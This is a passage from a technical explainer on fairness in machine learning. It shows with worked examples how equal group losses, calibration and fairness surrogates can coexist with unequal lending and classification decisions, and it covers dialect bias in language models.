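Fair decisions and equal losses are often compatible. The bank that lends to 45% of each group has demographic parity and equal error rates. A bank that lends to 85% of repayers and 15% of defaulters in every group has equalized odds and an error rate of 15% in each, whatever the base rates are. When base rates differ, a bank can have demographic parity, equalized odds and equal error rates together only if its decisions are no more accurate than a fair coin flip. The first two conditions together require TPR = FPR, and equal error rates then require FNR = FPR, so both TPR and FPR must be 50%.

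However, two conditions can be compatible without one implying the other. They are compatible if some classifier satisfies both, but the first implies the second only if every classifier that satisfies the first also satisfies the second.

Chzhen and Schreuder (2020), in *An example of prediction which complies with Demographic Parity*, worked out a case of compatibility for regression, where the model predicts a number such as a salary. The predictor cannot use the group as an input. Demographic parity here means that the predictions have the same distribution in both groups, so any threshold would select both groups equally often. A constant prediction satisfies this, but a useful predictor is harder to find. For example, if the features follow bell curves with different means and spreads in the two groups, no linear predictor except a constant has demographic parity.

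A small example shows how the construction works. Each group has 100 people, and the predictor knows only their occupation. Its best prediction for each person is the average salary in that person's occupation, in thousands of dollars.

| | Group A | Group B | Best prediction | Adjusted prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers | 60 | 20 | 70 | 60 |
| Clerks | 20 | 60 | 50 | 60 |
| Drivers | 20 | 20 | 55 | 55 |

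Group A has 40 more engineers than group B, and group B has 40 more clerks than group A. The remaining people in the two groups have matching features, so they get the same predictions, because the predictor doesn't use group membership. Demographic parity therefore depends only on the two surpluses. Chzhen and Schreuder rank the people in each surplus by their best prediction, then give people with the same rank in the two surpluses a new prediction halfway between their old ones. Everyone else with the same features also gets the new prediction. In the example, the new prediction is 60 for both engineers and clerks. Each group then has 80 predictions of 60 and 20 of 55.

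Going halfway also equalizes what Chzhen and Schreuder call the group-wise risk, the average squared distance between the new prediction and the best one. The risk is 80 in both groups, because the predictions for 80 people in each group moved by 10. If the predictor gave engineers and clerks 70 instead, demographic parity would still hold, but the risk would be 80 in group A and 240 in group B. Chzhen and Schreuder describe a family of predictors with demographic parity, and they prove that the halfway predictor has equal risks in both groups.

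This risk compares the prediction with the best prediction, whereas the group loss compares it with the person's actual salary. The unadjusted best prediction therefore has zero risk in both groups, even if it fits one of them badly. Suppose that the average actual salary in each occupation and group equals the best prediction, and that salaries vary around it with a standard deviation of 5 in group A and 10 in group B. The squared loss of the adjusted predictor is then 105 in group A and 180 in group B.

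Chzhen and Schreuder reject their own predictor for practical use, for a different reason. It effectively guesses the group from the features, because it has no access to the group itself, and treats people accordingly. The 20 engineers in group B lose 10 because most engineers are in group A, and the 20 clerks in group A gain 10. If group B is disadvantaged, the adjustment hurts the members of it who most resemble group A. Chzhen and Schreuder left open whether another predictor could have demographic parity and a smaller squared loss without using the group, and *Demographic parity in regression and classification within the unawareness framework* (2024) searches for the best such predictor.

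Their remedy is to let the predictor use the group. The most accurate predictor with demographic parity then has a known formula. It finds a person's rank within their group and predicts the average of the two groups' best predictions at that rank, weighted by group size. This removes the guessing, but the formula implies unequal risks whenever the groups differ in size. If group A makes up 80% of the population, its predictions move a fifth of the way towards group B's, and group B's move four fifths of the way towards group A's. The average squared change is therefore 16 times as large in the smaller group. Moving both groups' predictions halfway would make the changes equal, but it would raise the population's average squared change by 56%.

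## Does equal loss of the scores survive the threshold?

Banks and researchers usually train models on the log loss or the squared loss. Neither depends on the threshold, so a bank can change the threshold without changing any group's loss. If equal squared loss implied equal treatment, it would therefore have to do so at every threshold.

Suppose each group has 100 applicants, 50 of whom would repay. In group A, the model gives a score of 0.6 to everyone who would repay and 0.4 to everyone who would default. In group B, it gives 0.8 to 30 of the people who would repay, and 0.2 to the other 20 and to all 50 who would default. Every score in group A is 0.4 away from the true label, so the average squared loss is 0.16. In group B, 80 scores are 0.2 away and 20 are 0.8 away, so the average squared loss is (80 × 0.04 + 20 × 0.64) / 100, which is also 0.16. The average log losses are nearly equal,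 at 0.51 and 0.50.

| | Threshold 0.3 | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate, group A | 100% | 50% | 0% |
| Selection rate, group B | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| True positive rate, group A | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| True positive rate, group B | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Error rate, group A | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Error rate, group B | 20% | 20% | 20% |

At a threshold of 0.5, the bank makes no mistakes in group A, but it refuses 20 of the 50 good borrowers in group B. At 0.7, it refuses everyone in group A, and nothing changes in group B. So which group the bank treats worse depends on the threshold.

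The two groups have the same loss for different reasons. All of group A's loss comes from miscalibration, the distance between a score and the share of people with that score who repay. Most of group B's loss comes from poor sorting of people who repay from people who default. The bank could remove the miscalibration by replacing each score with the share who repay. In group A, which the model sorts perfectly, the scores would become 1 and 0, and the loss would fall to zero. In group B, everyone with a score of 0.8 repays, as do 20 of the 70 people with a score of 0.2, so the scores would become 1 and 0.29. The loss would still be 0.14, because those 20 people would have the same score as the 50 who default.

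Two groups with equal loss can still get unequal decisions, even when the scores are calibrated and the base rates are equal. Suppose a bank's model scores 100 people in each group on their probability of repaying a loan. In group A, 50 people score 0.7 and 50 score 0.3, while in group B, 20 score 0.9 and 80 score 0.4. If these scores are calibrated, half of each group would repay, and the average squared loss is 0.21 in both. But with a threshold of 0.5, the bank lends to 50 people in group A and 20 in group B, including 70% of those who would repay in A and 36% in B.

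### What a low loss does guarantee

*The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning* (Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt, 2018) shows that when developers minimize the loss and ignore fairness, a low loss brings calibration within groups. This result concerns the average loss over everyone, not whether the groups have equal losses.

The excess loss is the amount by which the model's average loss exceeds that of the best possible score, which is the true probability of repayment given a person's features and group. The calibration gap is the average distance between a person's score and the repayment rate among members of the same group with that score.

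For the squared loss, the argument is short. The excess loss equals the average squared distance between the model's score and the ideal score. Among members of a group who share a score, the repayment rate is the average of their ideal scores. So if the model's scores are close to the ideal ones, they are also close to the repayment rates, and the calibration gap is at most the square root of the excess loss. The general theorem by Liu and colleagues has a looser constant but also covers other losses, including the log loss:

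calibration gap ≤ 4 × √(excess loss / κ),

where κ is a constant that depends on the loss and equals 1 for the squared loss. The same bound holds for what they call the sufficiency gap, which is zero if people with the same score repay equally often in every group. For a single group, the bound is 2 × √(excess loss / (κ × the group's share of the population)), so the guarantee is weak for small minorities. If a group makes up 1% of the population, its gap could be as large as 20 times the square root of the excess loss.

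Because of the square root, a small excess loss permits a much larger calibration gap. Even under the tighter bound, an excess squared loss of 0.01 allows a gap of 10 percentage points. Liu and colleagues proved that no better rate is possible in the worst case. In their construction with n training examples, the excess loss shrinks in proportion to 1/n, but the calibration gap shrinks only as 1/√n.

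Excess loss can come from too little data, too simple a model, or features that lack information group membership would add. More data doesn't reduce the loss from this last source. In the earlier credit-history example, a model that uses only whether people have a credit history gives a score of 0.9 to those who do, but 100% of them repay in group A and 83% in group B. Its squared loss is 0.090, compared with 0.083 for the ideal score. On average, the scores differ from the groups' repayment rates by 8.0 points, and the square root of the excess loss is 8.2 points, so the tighter bound is almost exact here.

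### The fairness that a low loss rules out

Liu and colleagues also showed that a model with a nearly ideal score must violate two other criteria when base rates differ. They measured both violations on average scores. The separation gap is a version of the violation of equalized odds. It compares the average score of repayers in each group with the average for all repayers, does the same for defaulters, and averages the differences. The independence gap corresponds to demographic parity and compares each group's average score with the overall average. Their lower bounds are

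separation gap ≥ C × Q − 2 × √(excess loss / κ),

independence gap ≥ Q − 2 × √(excess loss / κ).

Q is the average distance between a group's base rate and the overall base rate. C is the share of the variation in outcomes that even the ideal score can't predict. If perfect prediction is possible, C is zero and the first bound is trivial, as it should be, since a perfect score satisfies equalized odds.

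The reason for this conflict is easiest to see in a formula that Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017), in *On Fairness and Calibration*, took from Kleinberg and colleagues. If scores are calibrated, a group's average score equals its base rate p. Write s₁ for the average score of repayers and s₀ for that of defaulters. Then p = p × s₁ + (1 − p) × s₀, which can be rearranged as

1 − s₁ = [(1 − p) / p] × s₀.

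If two groups have different base rates, this formula gives a different line for each. The lines meet only at s₀ = 0 and s₁ = 1, where prediction is perfect. Unless prediction is perfect for both groups, their calibrated scores will have different averages for repayers, defaulters or both.

However, these results are about average scores, and decisions can behave differently. Suppose each group has 100 applicants, the scores below are ideal, and the bank lends to everyone who scores above 0.5.

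| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People above the threshold | 80, all with a score of 0.9 | 60, all with a score of 0.6 |
| People below the threshold | 20, all with a score of 0.4 | 40, all with a score of 0.1 |
| Base rate | 80% | 40% |
| Average score of repayers | 0.85 | 0.55 |
| Average score of defaulters | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| True positive rate | 90% | 90% |
| False positive rate | 40% | 40% |

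The separation gap here is 12.5 points, the smallest possible when C is 0.625 and Q is 0.2. Repayers in group A score 30 points higher on average than repayers in group B, so the scores violate separation. The decisions still satisfy equalized odds, because 0.9 and 0.6 fall on the same side of the threshold.

The bounds also weaken quickly as the model gets worse. In this example the ideal squared loss is 0.15, and at a loss of 0.154 the lower bound on the separation gap is already roughly zero. A model with that loss may still have a large gap, but the theorem no longer guarantees one.

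Experiments suggest that the pattern is common anyway. Liu and colleagues trained logistic regressions on the Adult census data, with 48,842 people, and on the Broward County data behind the COMPAS dispute. On Adult, the 95% confidence intervals for the share of high earners overlapped between men and women, and between racial groups, at every tenth of the score range. They still overlapped when the model didn't see sex or race, although the calibration was slightly worse. As the training data grew, the log loss and the sufficiency gap fell, but the separation gap didn't. On the smaller Broward data, the separation gap by race settled at about 5 points while the sufficiency gap kept falling. For gender, the sufficiency gap stayed near 3 points even as data were added.

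### One threshold and two distributions of risk

The equalized-odds example depends on an odd arrangement of scores, in which the groups alternate as the score rises. Everyone at 0.1 and 0.6 is in group B, and everyone at 0.4 and 0.9 is in group A. In real populations, a group with a higher base rate often becomes steadily more common as the score rises. Camp (2025) proved in *Algorithmic fairness with monotone likelihood ratios* that in such cases the decisions must be unequal as well.

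The theorem has two conditions. First, people with the same score must have the same rate of positive outcomes in both groups, and that rate must rise with the score. This is weaker than calibration within groups, since the score doesn't have to equal the rate. Second, the share of group A with a given score, divided by the share of group B with that score, must never fall as the score rises, which is called the monotone likelihood ratio property. Under these conditions, if A has the higher base rate, then A has a higher selection rate, true positive rate and false positive rate than B at every threshold that selects some people but not all.

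The share of a group's repayers at each score equals the share of the whole group at that score, times the repayment rate at that score, divided by the group's base rate. The repayment rate at each score is the same in both groups, so it cancels when A's share is divided by B's. The ratio of A's share to B's therefore rises with the score among repayers, just as it does in the groups as a whole. A larger share of A's repayers then lies above any threshold, so A has the higher true positive rate. The same argument works for defaulters.

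An example with three possible scores shows that equal losses make no difference to this result. The scores are calibrated in both groups, and each group has 100 applicants.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Scores of 0.8 / 0.5 / 0.2 | 50 / 30 / 20 people | 20 / 30 / 50 people |
| Base rate | 59% | 41% |
| Squared loss | 0.187 | 0.187 |
| **Threshold 0.6:** selection rate | 50% | 20% |
| True positive rate | 68% | 39% |
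| False positive rate | 24% | 7% |
| Error rate | 29% | 29% |
| **Threshold 0.4:** selection rate | 80% | 50% |
| True positive rate | 93% | 76% |
| False positive rate | 61% | 32% |
| Error rate | 29% | 29% |

The log and hinge losses are also equal, because a calibrated score of 0.8 is as uncertain as one of 0.2. An auditor could compare the groups on all four common losses and find no difference, although the bank selects group A 30 percentage points more often at either threshold.

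Camp also gave lower bounds on the disparities. Either the group with the lower base rate has a false negative rate higher by a factor of at least the ratio of the base rates, or the other group has a false positive rate higher by a factor of at least the ratio of the negative outcome rates. A similar pair of bounds applies to the shares of each group that the classifier selects and refuses.

COMPAS roughly meets both conditions. Camp found that Black and white defendants with the same score reoffended at similar rates, and that the ratio of Black to white defendants rose with the score. The bounds then follow from the base rates in ProPublica's data, which were 51.4% for Black defendants and 39.4% for white defendants.

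| | Ratio in ProPublica's data | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| False negative rate, white to Black | 1.70 | 1.31 |
| False positive rate, Black to white | 1.91 | 1.25 |
| Share flagged, Black to white | 1.69 | 1.31 |
| Share not flagged, white to Black | 1.58 | 1.25 |

The theorem requires only one bound in each pair to hold, but all four do. The distributions of scores explain why the tool caught a larger share of Black recidivists, which Northpointe's defence that its flags were equally reliable did not. The explanation leaves open why the distributions differ.

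Camp uses policing to argue that error rates are a poor guide to unfairness. Suppose the police in a county start arresting many more Black residents for minor offences. The new defendants have low risk scores, and most of them are neither flagged nor arrested again. The false positive rate for Black defendants falls towards the rate for white defendants, even though the police have become less fair and the tool hasn't changed how it treats earlier defendants. This happens because the rates depend on people far from the threshold, for whom the decision was never in doubt. Statisticians call this the problem of infra-marginality.

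Group losses have the same weakness. In the three-score example, suppose we add 100 people with a calibrated score of 0.1 to group A. None of them gets a loan at the threshold of 0.6. Group A's false positive rate drops from 24% to 8%, close to group B's 7%, and its squared loss drops from 0.187 to 0.139. The two groups' losses were equal and now differ, even though no earlier applicant's score or decision has changed.

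### Language models and dialects

Language models can be used to compare losses with decisions on real text. They assign a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word), and their usual loss is the log loss. Perplexity is the exponential of the average log loss per token, so if a model's average log loss is equal on two sets of text, its perplexity is too. Some researchers treat a difference in perplexity as a sign of bias in itself. *Evaluate Bias without Manual Test Sets* (2025) describes a test that computes perplexity for different demographic variants and checks whether the difference is statistically significant.

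*Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a defendant's dialect changes the verdicts of language models. The prompts presented tweets as the defendant's words, either in African American English, a dialect with its own grammar, or in standardized American English, and never mentioned race. The study then compared the probabilities that the models gave to different verdicts. Across the models, the conviction rate was 68.7% for the African American English texts and 62.1% for the others. When the prompt stated that the defendant had committed murder, the models gave a death sentence a higher probability than life in prison in 27.7% of cases for the African American English texts and 22.8% for the others.

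The same paper reports each model's perplexities, so we can calculate how much harder the dialect was to predict. The ranges cover models of different sizes.

| Model | Perplexity on African American English, as a multiple of the standard-English figure | Gap in conviction rates | Gap in death sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 3.6 to 4.8 | 11.8 points | 3.4 points |
| GPT-2 | 3.1 to 3.3 | 3.7 points | 10.2 points |
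| T5 | 2.1 to 2.8 | not measured | 0.1 points |
| GPT-3.5 | 1.9 | 18.0 points | 10.8 points |

GPT-3.5 had the smallest relative difference in perplexity and the largest gaps in decisions. Comparisons between sizes of the same model are more informative, because different models vary in design and training data, and the perplexities for RoBERTa and T5 are approximations. From the smallest T5 model to the largest, perplexity on African American English fell from 89 to 21, and the ratio between the dialects fell from 2.8 to 2.1. But the strength of the model's hidden stereotypes about speakers of African American English, where zero means none, rose from 0.005 to 0.113. RoBERTa showed the same pattern, while GPT-2's stereotypes hardly changed with size. So making the loss smaller and less unequal didn't reduce the prejudice.

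More recent evidence is mixed. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tested six open-weight models from 2024 and 2025 on tweets in African American English and their translations into standard English. In one task, the models labeled the sentiment of each text as positive, negative or neutral. A consistent model would give both versions of a tweet the same label. In another, the models read the start of a tweet in the dialect and chose between a continuation in the dialect and one in standard English.

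| Model | Perplexity, dialect / standard | Ratio | Same sentiment label | Chose the dialect continuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 | 133 / 56 | 2.4 | 80% | 43% |
| Mistral | 83 / 23 | 3.6 | 79% | 30% |
| Phi-3 | 86 / 21 | 4.2 | 73% | 33% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 68 / 16 | 4.4 | 51% | 41% |
| Phi-4 | 124 / 27 | 4.6 | 74% | 39% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 143 / 28 | 5.1 | 55% | 44% |

Llama had the lowest perplexity in both dialects but the least consistent labels. The ratio of perplexities tracks consistency somewhat better, since the two models with the smallest ratios were also the most consistent. But the ratio doesn't predict which continuation a model chooses. DeepSeek-R1 had the largest ratio and still chose the dialect most often.

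Dialect doesn't explain all of the inconsistency, because Llama and DeepSeek-R1 often changed their label between two versions of the same tweet that were both in African American English. Among tweets where Llama gave both of these versions the same label, it still gave the standard-English version a different label 48% of the time. Gemma-3's choice of continuation also varied with the test. It chose the dialect 63% of the time in the study's main audit but only 43% of the time on the test data in the table.

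An intervention in the same study shows more clearly that loss and decisions can change by very different amounts. It added a fixed vector, pointing from standard English towards the dialect, to some of a model's internal activations. For Phi-3, this lowered perplexity on the dialect by only 3.5% but raised the share of dialect choices from 33% to 57%. For Phi-4, conventional fine-tuning lowered perplexity by 8.8% but raised the share only from 39% to 45%. A small change in loss can change many decisions if many of the choices were close, as when many applicants' scores lie just below a bank's threshold.

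None of these comparisons holds the loss equal. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) came closer in *Fairness or Fluency?* by controlling for it statistically. They asked language models which of two answers to a question was better, when one was in English and the other in another language. Most of the models favoured English answers. The models also tended to prefer the answer with the lower perplexity, but the correlation was only about −0.3 to −0.4, so perplexity accounted for roughly 9% to 16% of the variation in preferences. With the difference in perplexity held fixed, a model was still more likely to pick an English answer when the alternative was in Chinese than when it was also in English. Language added the most to what perplexity explained for languages with little training data, such as Yoruba.

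The perplexity measurements here were noisy because another model first rewrote the answers in the judge's own style. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that this noise could make perplexity look less important than it is, and language more important. Still, the result is the closest real-world counterpart to the numerical examples, with similar losses but different decisions.

The gaps in decisions are hard to measure consistently. *FairFund-Bench* (2026), which tests how language models allocate resources, notes that earlier audits reached contradictory conclusions even about the same models. Some found that models favoured women and ethnic minorities, while others found the reverse or no bias. One possible reason is that some audits asked the model to rate candidates one at a time, and others asked it to choose among several. Both procedures turn a model's judgements into decisions, and the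 model's perplexity is the same under both.

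## If training constrains a smooth stand-in for the decision, are the decisions fair?

Decisions can stay very unequal even when training equalizes a smooth stand-in for them. A bank that wants equal selection rates can make them a condition of training instead of relying on a fair loss to produce them. But the usual training methods can't work with the selection rate itself, so researchers replace the yes-or-no decision with a smooth function of the score, called a surrogate, and impose the condition on that. Whether the decisions are then fair depends on the surrogate, the model and the threshold.

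### Why training needs a surrogate

Suppose a model gives each applicant a raw score, which can be any number, and the bank lends to everyone who scores above 0. A group's selection rate is then the average of a step function, which is 1 for a positive score and 0 otherwise. As Buyl, Defrance and De Bie (2023) note in *FAIRRET*, this function has a slope of zero everywhere except at the threshold, where it jumps. Gradient descent, the usual training method, uses slopes to adjust a model, so the selection rate gives it no guidance.

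A surrogate φ replaces the step function with one that has a usable slope. Instead of the gap in selection rates, training then limits

(average of φ(score) in group A) − (average of φ(score) in group B).

If the averages include only people who would repay, this becomes a surrogate for equal opportunity.

### Equal average scores

The simplest surrogate is the score itself. Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2017), in *Fairness Constraints*, used it to approximate the "80% rule", a standard supported by the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, under which one group's selection rate must be at least 80% of the other's. They limited the covariance between group membership and the signed distance from the decision boundary, which in their linear models is the raw score. (The covariance in their paper on disparate mistreatment counts only misclassified people.) If a is group A's share of the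 training data, then

covariance = a × (1 − a) × [(average score in A) − (average score in B)].

A covariance of zero therefore means that the groups have equal average scores. For linear models the constraint is convex, so training remains easy. The model also doesn't need an applicant's group as an input when it makes a decision.

Donini and others (2018) did the same for equal opportunity, using average scores among people whose true label is positive. Lohaus, Perrot and von Luxburg (2020) show in *Too Relaxed to Be Fair* that, apart from this restriction, the two constraints differ only by a constant factor. The constraint used by Donini and others is also an equal-loss condition if a repayer's loss falls linearly as the score s rises, for example as (1 − s)/2, because repayers in two groups then have the same average loss exactly when they have the same average score.

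Suppose four applicants in group A score 1, 1, 1 and −3, and four in group B score −1, −1, −1 and 3. Both groups average 0, so the linear constraint holds, but the bank lends to 75% of group A and 25% of group B. If all eight would repay, the linear loss averages 0.5 in each group, while the true positive rates are 75% and 25%. With larger groups, the gap can approach 100 percentage points. If 99 people in group A score 1 and one scores −99, and group B has the same scores with the signs reversed, the averages are still equal, but the selection rates are 99% and 1%.

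The constraint can also exclude classifiers that are fair. Suppose the scores are 1, 1, −1 and −1 in group A, and 3, 3, −1 and −1 in group B. The bank lends to half of each group, but the average scores are 0 and 1, so the covariance is not zero. Zafar and colleagues wrote that equal selection rates make the covariance approximately zero with enough training data, but adding more copies of these applicants leaves the averages unchanged. *Fairness-aware Classification* (Zhang, Wu and Wu, 2019) gives an example of each failure. In the first, the surrogate difference is zero, but the selection rates differ by 25 percentage points. In the second, the selection rates are equal, but the surrogate difference is 0.5.

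### The constraint ignores the threshold

Many models have an intercept, a constant that they add to every score. Lohaus and colleagues proved that the linear constraint doesn't depend on it. Adding 2 to every score raises both averages by 2, so the difference between them stays the same. The decisions can change a great deal, because adding 2 has the same effect as lowering the threshold by 2. In the example with eight applicants:

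| Added to every score | Selection rate, group A | Selection rate, group B | Difference in average scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0% | 25% | 0 |
| 0 | 75% | 25% | 0 |
| 2 | 75% | 100% | 0 |
| 4 | 100% | 100% | 0 |

The intercept determines which group the bank favours, and the constraint does not affect the intercept. Another part of the training objective, usually the loss, sets it.

Lohaus and colleagues also generated 600 artificial data points and mapped the true selection gap for linear classifiers with many different slopes and intercepts. They did the same for four surrogates. The one from the paper on disparate mistreatment came closer to the true gap than the linear surrogate did, but none of the four was small for the same classifiers as the true gap.

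### Flexible models get around it

A flexible model can give a few people extreme scores without changing anyone else's. Like the −3 and the 3 in the example, these scores can equalize the averages while most decisions stay the same. Lohaus and colleagues tested this on 1,000 people from the Adult census data, with a range of tolerances for the linear constraint. Tightening the constraint reduced the selection gap only when they also forced the model to be simple.

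In the main experiments, they required the average scores to be exactly equal in training and measured the results on new data. The simple model below is linear. The flexible model, which uses a radial basis function kernel, scores people by their similarity to people in the training data and can draw curved boundaries.

| Data and model | Difference in average scores, without → with the constraint of Zafar and colleagues | Gap in selection rates, without → with |
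|---|---|---|
| Adult, simple | 0.86 → 0.00 | 25 → 0 points |
| Adult, flexible | 0.52 → 0.02 | 21 → 20 points |
| Dutch census, simple | 0.59 → 0.03 | 17 → 3 points |
| Dutch census, flexible | 0.50 → 0.07 | 16 → 13 points |
| CelebA, simple | 0.51 → 0.02 | 25 → 21 points |
| CelebA, flexible | 0.46 → 0.02 | 20 → 17 points |
| Communities and Crime, simple | 3.25 → 0.09 | 65 → 15 points |
| Communities and Crime, flexible | 2.64 → 0.22 | 67 → 45 points |

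The constraint removed most of the difference in average scores in every row, but its effect on decisions varied widely. The selection gap barely changed for the flexible model on Adult. Simple models usually did better, though not on CelebA, where models predict from descriptions of celebrity photographs whether the person is smiling, and the groups are men and women. The simple model on Adult achieved its perfect result by predicting a low income for practically everyone, and its error rate of 24% was the same as that of a constant prediction.

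The constraint of Donini and others was designed for equal opportunity, but it also left most of the gap in true positive rates on CelebA. The gap fell from 26 to 22 percentage points with the simple model and from 16 to 15 with the flexible one.

These results depend partly on how Lohaus and colleagues chose the models' other settings, such as the penalty on complexity. They picked the most accurate settings. When they instead used a procedure from Donini and others, which keeps the settings with at least 90% of the best accuracy and then picks the fairest, the linear constraints did as well as the best methods on most datasets but still failed on CelebA with the simple model. Lohaus and colleagues object that it is then unclear whether the constraint or the choice of settings produces the fairness. The procedure has a clear advantage over the constraint alone because it measures how fair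 the decisions are.

### A guarantee that comes after training

Donini and others gave a condition under which equal average scores do imply nearly equal decisions. Write the sign of a score as 1 if it is positive and −1 if it is negative. A group's selection rate is then (1 + average sign) / 2, so the gap in selection rates is half the difference in average signs. If each group's average score is close to its average sign, the scores are a good substitute for the decisions. This leads to the bound

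gap in selection rates ≤ |difference in average scores| + Δ.

To find Δ, take the distance between the average sign and the average score in each group, and average the two distances.

In the example with eight applicants, the average sign is 0.5 in group A and −0.5 in group B, and both average scores are 0. So Δ is 0.5, and the bound allows a gap of up to 50 points, which is the true gap. But if the bank adds 2 to every score, Δ rises to 1.25 while the true gap falls to 25 points. The bound is then 125 points, which is no use because no gap can exceed 100.

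Lohaus and colleagues object that the condition can't help during training. It isn't convex, so Donini and others checked it only after training the classifier. By then, anyone with the same data can compute the true gap by counting the decisions. The condition would be more useful if someone could show in advance that Δ is small for every classifier of some type, but Lohaus and colleagues consider it unclear whether such a type exists.

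### Bounds that are too far apart

Zhang and colleagues tried to build a guarantee into training. They wrote the selection gap as

(selection rate in A) + (refusal rate in B) − 1

and replaced both rates with surrogates. A convex function that is never below the step function gives an upper bound on the gap, and a concave function that is never above it gives a lower bound. Limiting the upper bound from above and the lower bound from below keeps the training problem convex.

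Lohaus and colleagues examined a version from another paper by the same three researchers, which uses max(0, 1 + s) for the upper bound and min(1, s) for the lower bound. For the eight applicants, the upper bound is 2 and the lower bound is −1, while the true gap is 0.5. Let D be the difference in average scores. Since max(0, 1 + s) is at least 1 + s, the upper bound is at least D + 1. Since min(1, s) is at most s, the lower bound is at most D − 1. The bounds are therefore always at least 2 apart, so they can both lie within a tolerance only if it is at least 1, and no gap can be larger than 1.

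Zhang and colleagues derived adjusted limits on each bound from the data, instead of using the tolerance itself, so that any classifier that meets them has a true gap within the tolerance. But on the artificial data, Lohaus and colleagues found that no classifier could meet the adjusted limits for any tolerance up to 1.13. If the bank allowed no gap in one direction, the tolerance in the other had to exceed 1.95. The guarantee is correct, but on these data it applies either to no classifier or to a tolerance that every classifier satisfies. The method may still be useful without the guarantee, since in experiments on real data Zhang and colleagues reported better accuracy than earlier methods at the same level of fairness.

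They also described a case in which a bank needs no surrogate. The largest possible selection gap in favour of group A comes from selecting everyone whose features are more common in A than in B, and the opposite rule gives the largest gap in favour of B. If both gaps are within the tolerance, every classifier that uses only those features meets the fairness constraint. In their example, a college admits students by whether their grades are high or low, and 51% of men and 48% of women have high grades. No rule based only on this feature can produce a gap of more than 3 percentage points.

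### Searching for a fair classifier

Lohaus and colleagues proposed a method called SearchFair, which uses a surrogate during training but checks the actual decisions. It trains a classifier to minimize

loss + λ × (surrogate for the selection gap) + β × (penalty on complexity).

The surrogate here is positive if the model favours group A and negative if it favours group B. Suppose with λ = 0 the bank selects group A 20 percentage points more often, and with λ = 1 it selects group B 10 points more often. If the gap changes continuously with λ, it must be zero somewhere in between. SearchFair tries λ = 0.5 and counts the decisions. If they still favour A, it searches between 0.5 and 1, and otherwise between 0 and 0.5. In the experiments it halved the interval ten times.

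Most of the theory goes into proving that the gap does change continuously. The main requirement is that the objective be strongly convex, meaning that it curves upward by at least a fixed amount m in every direction. If the surrogate also stays between −B and B, then changing λ to λ′ moves the trained classifier by at most

√(8B/m) × √|λ − λ′|.

A small change in λ therefore changes the scores only slightly, and it changes few decisions as long as almost nobody scores exactly 0. The proof doesn't cover standard neural networks, because their objectives aren't convex.

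For this to work, the surrogate only has to push the true gap from one side of zero to the other, even if it doesn't approximate that gap closely. On CelebA with the simple model, SearchFair reduced the selection gap from 25 points to 2, while the error rate rose from 16% to 19%. The average scores of the two groups still differed by 0.42, so the linear constraint would have ruled this classifier out.

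The guarantee applies to the whole population, but SearchFair estimates the gap from a sample. The guarantee also doesn't cover accuracy. With the flexible model on Adult, SearchFair reached a gap of 1 point with an error rate of 24%, no better than predicting a low income for everyone. On Communities and Crime, the error rate rose from about 15% to over 30%, close to the 34% from predicting the same outcome every time. A method by Cotter and others (2019), which solves a non-convex problem, was about as fair as SearchFair and had similar error rates. Lohaus and colleagues proved separately that a classifier can be both fair and accurate if a measure of similarity between people separates positives from negatives well, by a margin that doesn't depend on the group. To use this result, a bank would have to find such a measure.

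### The surrogate gap

The surrogate gap measures how far a surrogate is from the decisions. Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Fairness Surrogate Functions in Algorithmic Fairness*, define it as

(gap in selection rates) − (difference in the average of φ).

If training reduces the second term to zero, all the remaining unfairness comes from the surrogate gap. Each person contributes their decision (1 or 0) minus φ(score), divided by the size of their group, with the sign reversed for group B. With the linear surrogate, a person who scores 1 contributes nothing, because the decision and the surrogate are both 1. The decision minus the surrogate is −9 for a person who scores 10 and −99 for one who scores 100. A few people far from the boundary can therefore outweigh everyone else.

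Extreme scores can be common in real data. Yao and colleagues trained logistic regressions on three datasets and counted the scores that a standard box plot marks as outliers. These made up 7.6% of the scores on Adult, 5.1% on COMPAS and 0.8% on Bank Marketing, which records whether a bank's clients signed up for a deposit. Almost all the outliers were on the positive side. Bendekgey and Sudderth (2021) showed on artificial data that a single extreme point can greatly shift the decision boundary when training uses a linear constraint.

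A bounded surrogate limits this effect. The sigmoid function σ(s) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)) rises from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 at the threshold, so it never differs from the decision by more than 0.5. For people far from the boundary it is almost exactly 1 or 0, and they add almost nothing. Yao and colleagues proposed a steeper version, σ(w × s), where a larger w brings the curve closer to the step function. For the eight applicants, the surrogates give these values:

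| | Average, group A | Average, group B | Difference | Surrogate gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual decisions | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 | none |
| Linear | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Log-sigmoid, −log σ(−s) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Sigmoid | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.12 | 0.38 |
| Sigmoid with w = 4 | 0.74 | 0.26 | 0.47 | 0.03 |

The log-sigmoid is curved but has no upper limit, and here it captures none of the gap, like the linear surrogate. The ordinary sigmoid captures about a quarter of the gap, and the steeper sigmoid captures nearly all of it.

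This gives a simple guarantee. If everyone's surrogate value is within γ of the decision, each group's average is off by at most γ, so

gap in selection rates ≤ |difference in the average of φ| + 2γ.

People near the threshold are the exception, since the sigmoid is close to 0.5 for them whatever the decision. If they make up 5% of each group, the bound grows by up to 5 points. A steeper curve puts fewer people in this range, but it is flatter everywhere else, which brings back the original problem with training. For an applicant who scores 1, the slope is 0.20 with w = 1, 0.07 with w = 4 and 0.000002 with w = 16.

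### How much bounded surrogates help

Yao and colleagues compared five surrogates, all with linear classifiers. The table shows the gap in selection rates on new data, with accuracy in brackets. The groups are men and women in Adult, Black and white defendants in COMPAS, and clients aged 25 to 60 and all other clients in Bank Marketing.

| Surrogate | Adult | Bank Marketing | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|---|
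| No constraint | 18.2 points (83.8%) | 19.2 points (91.0%) | 28.1 points (66.6%) |
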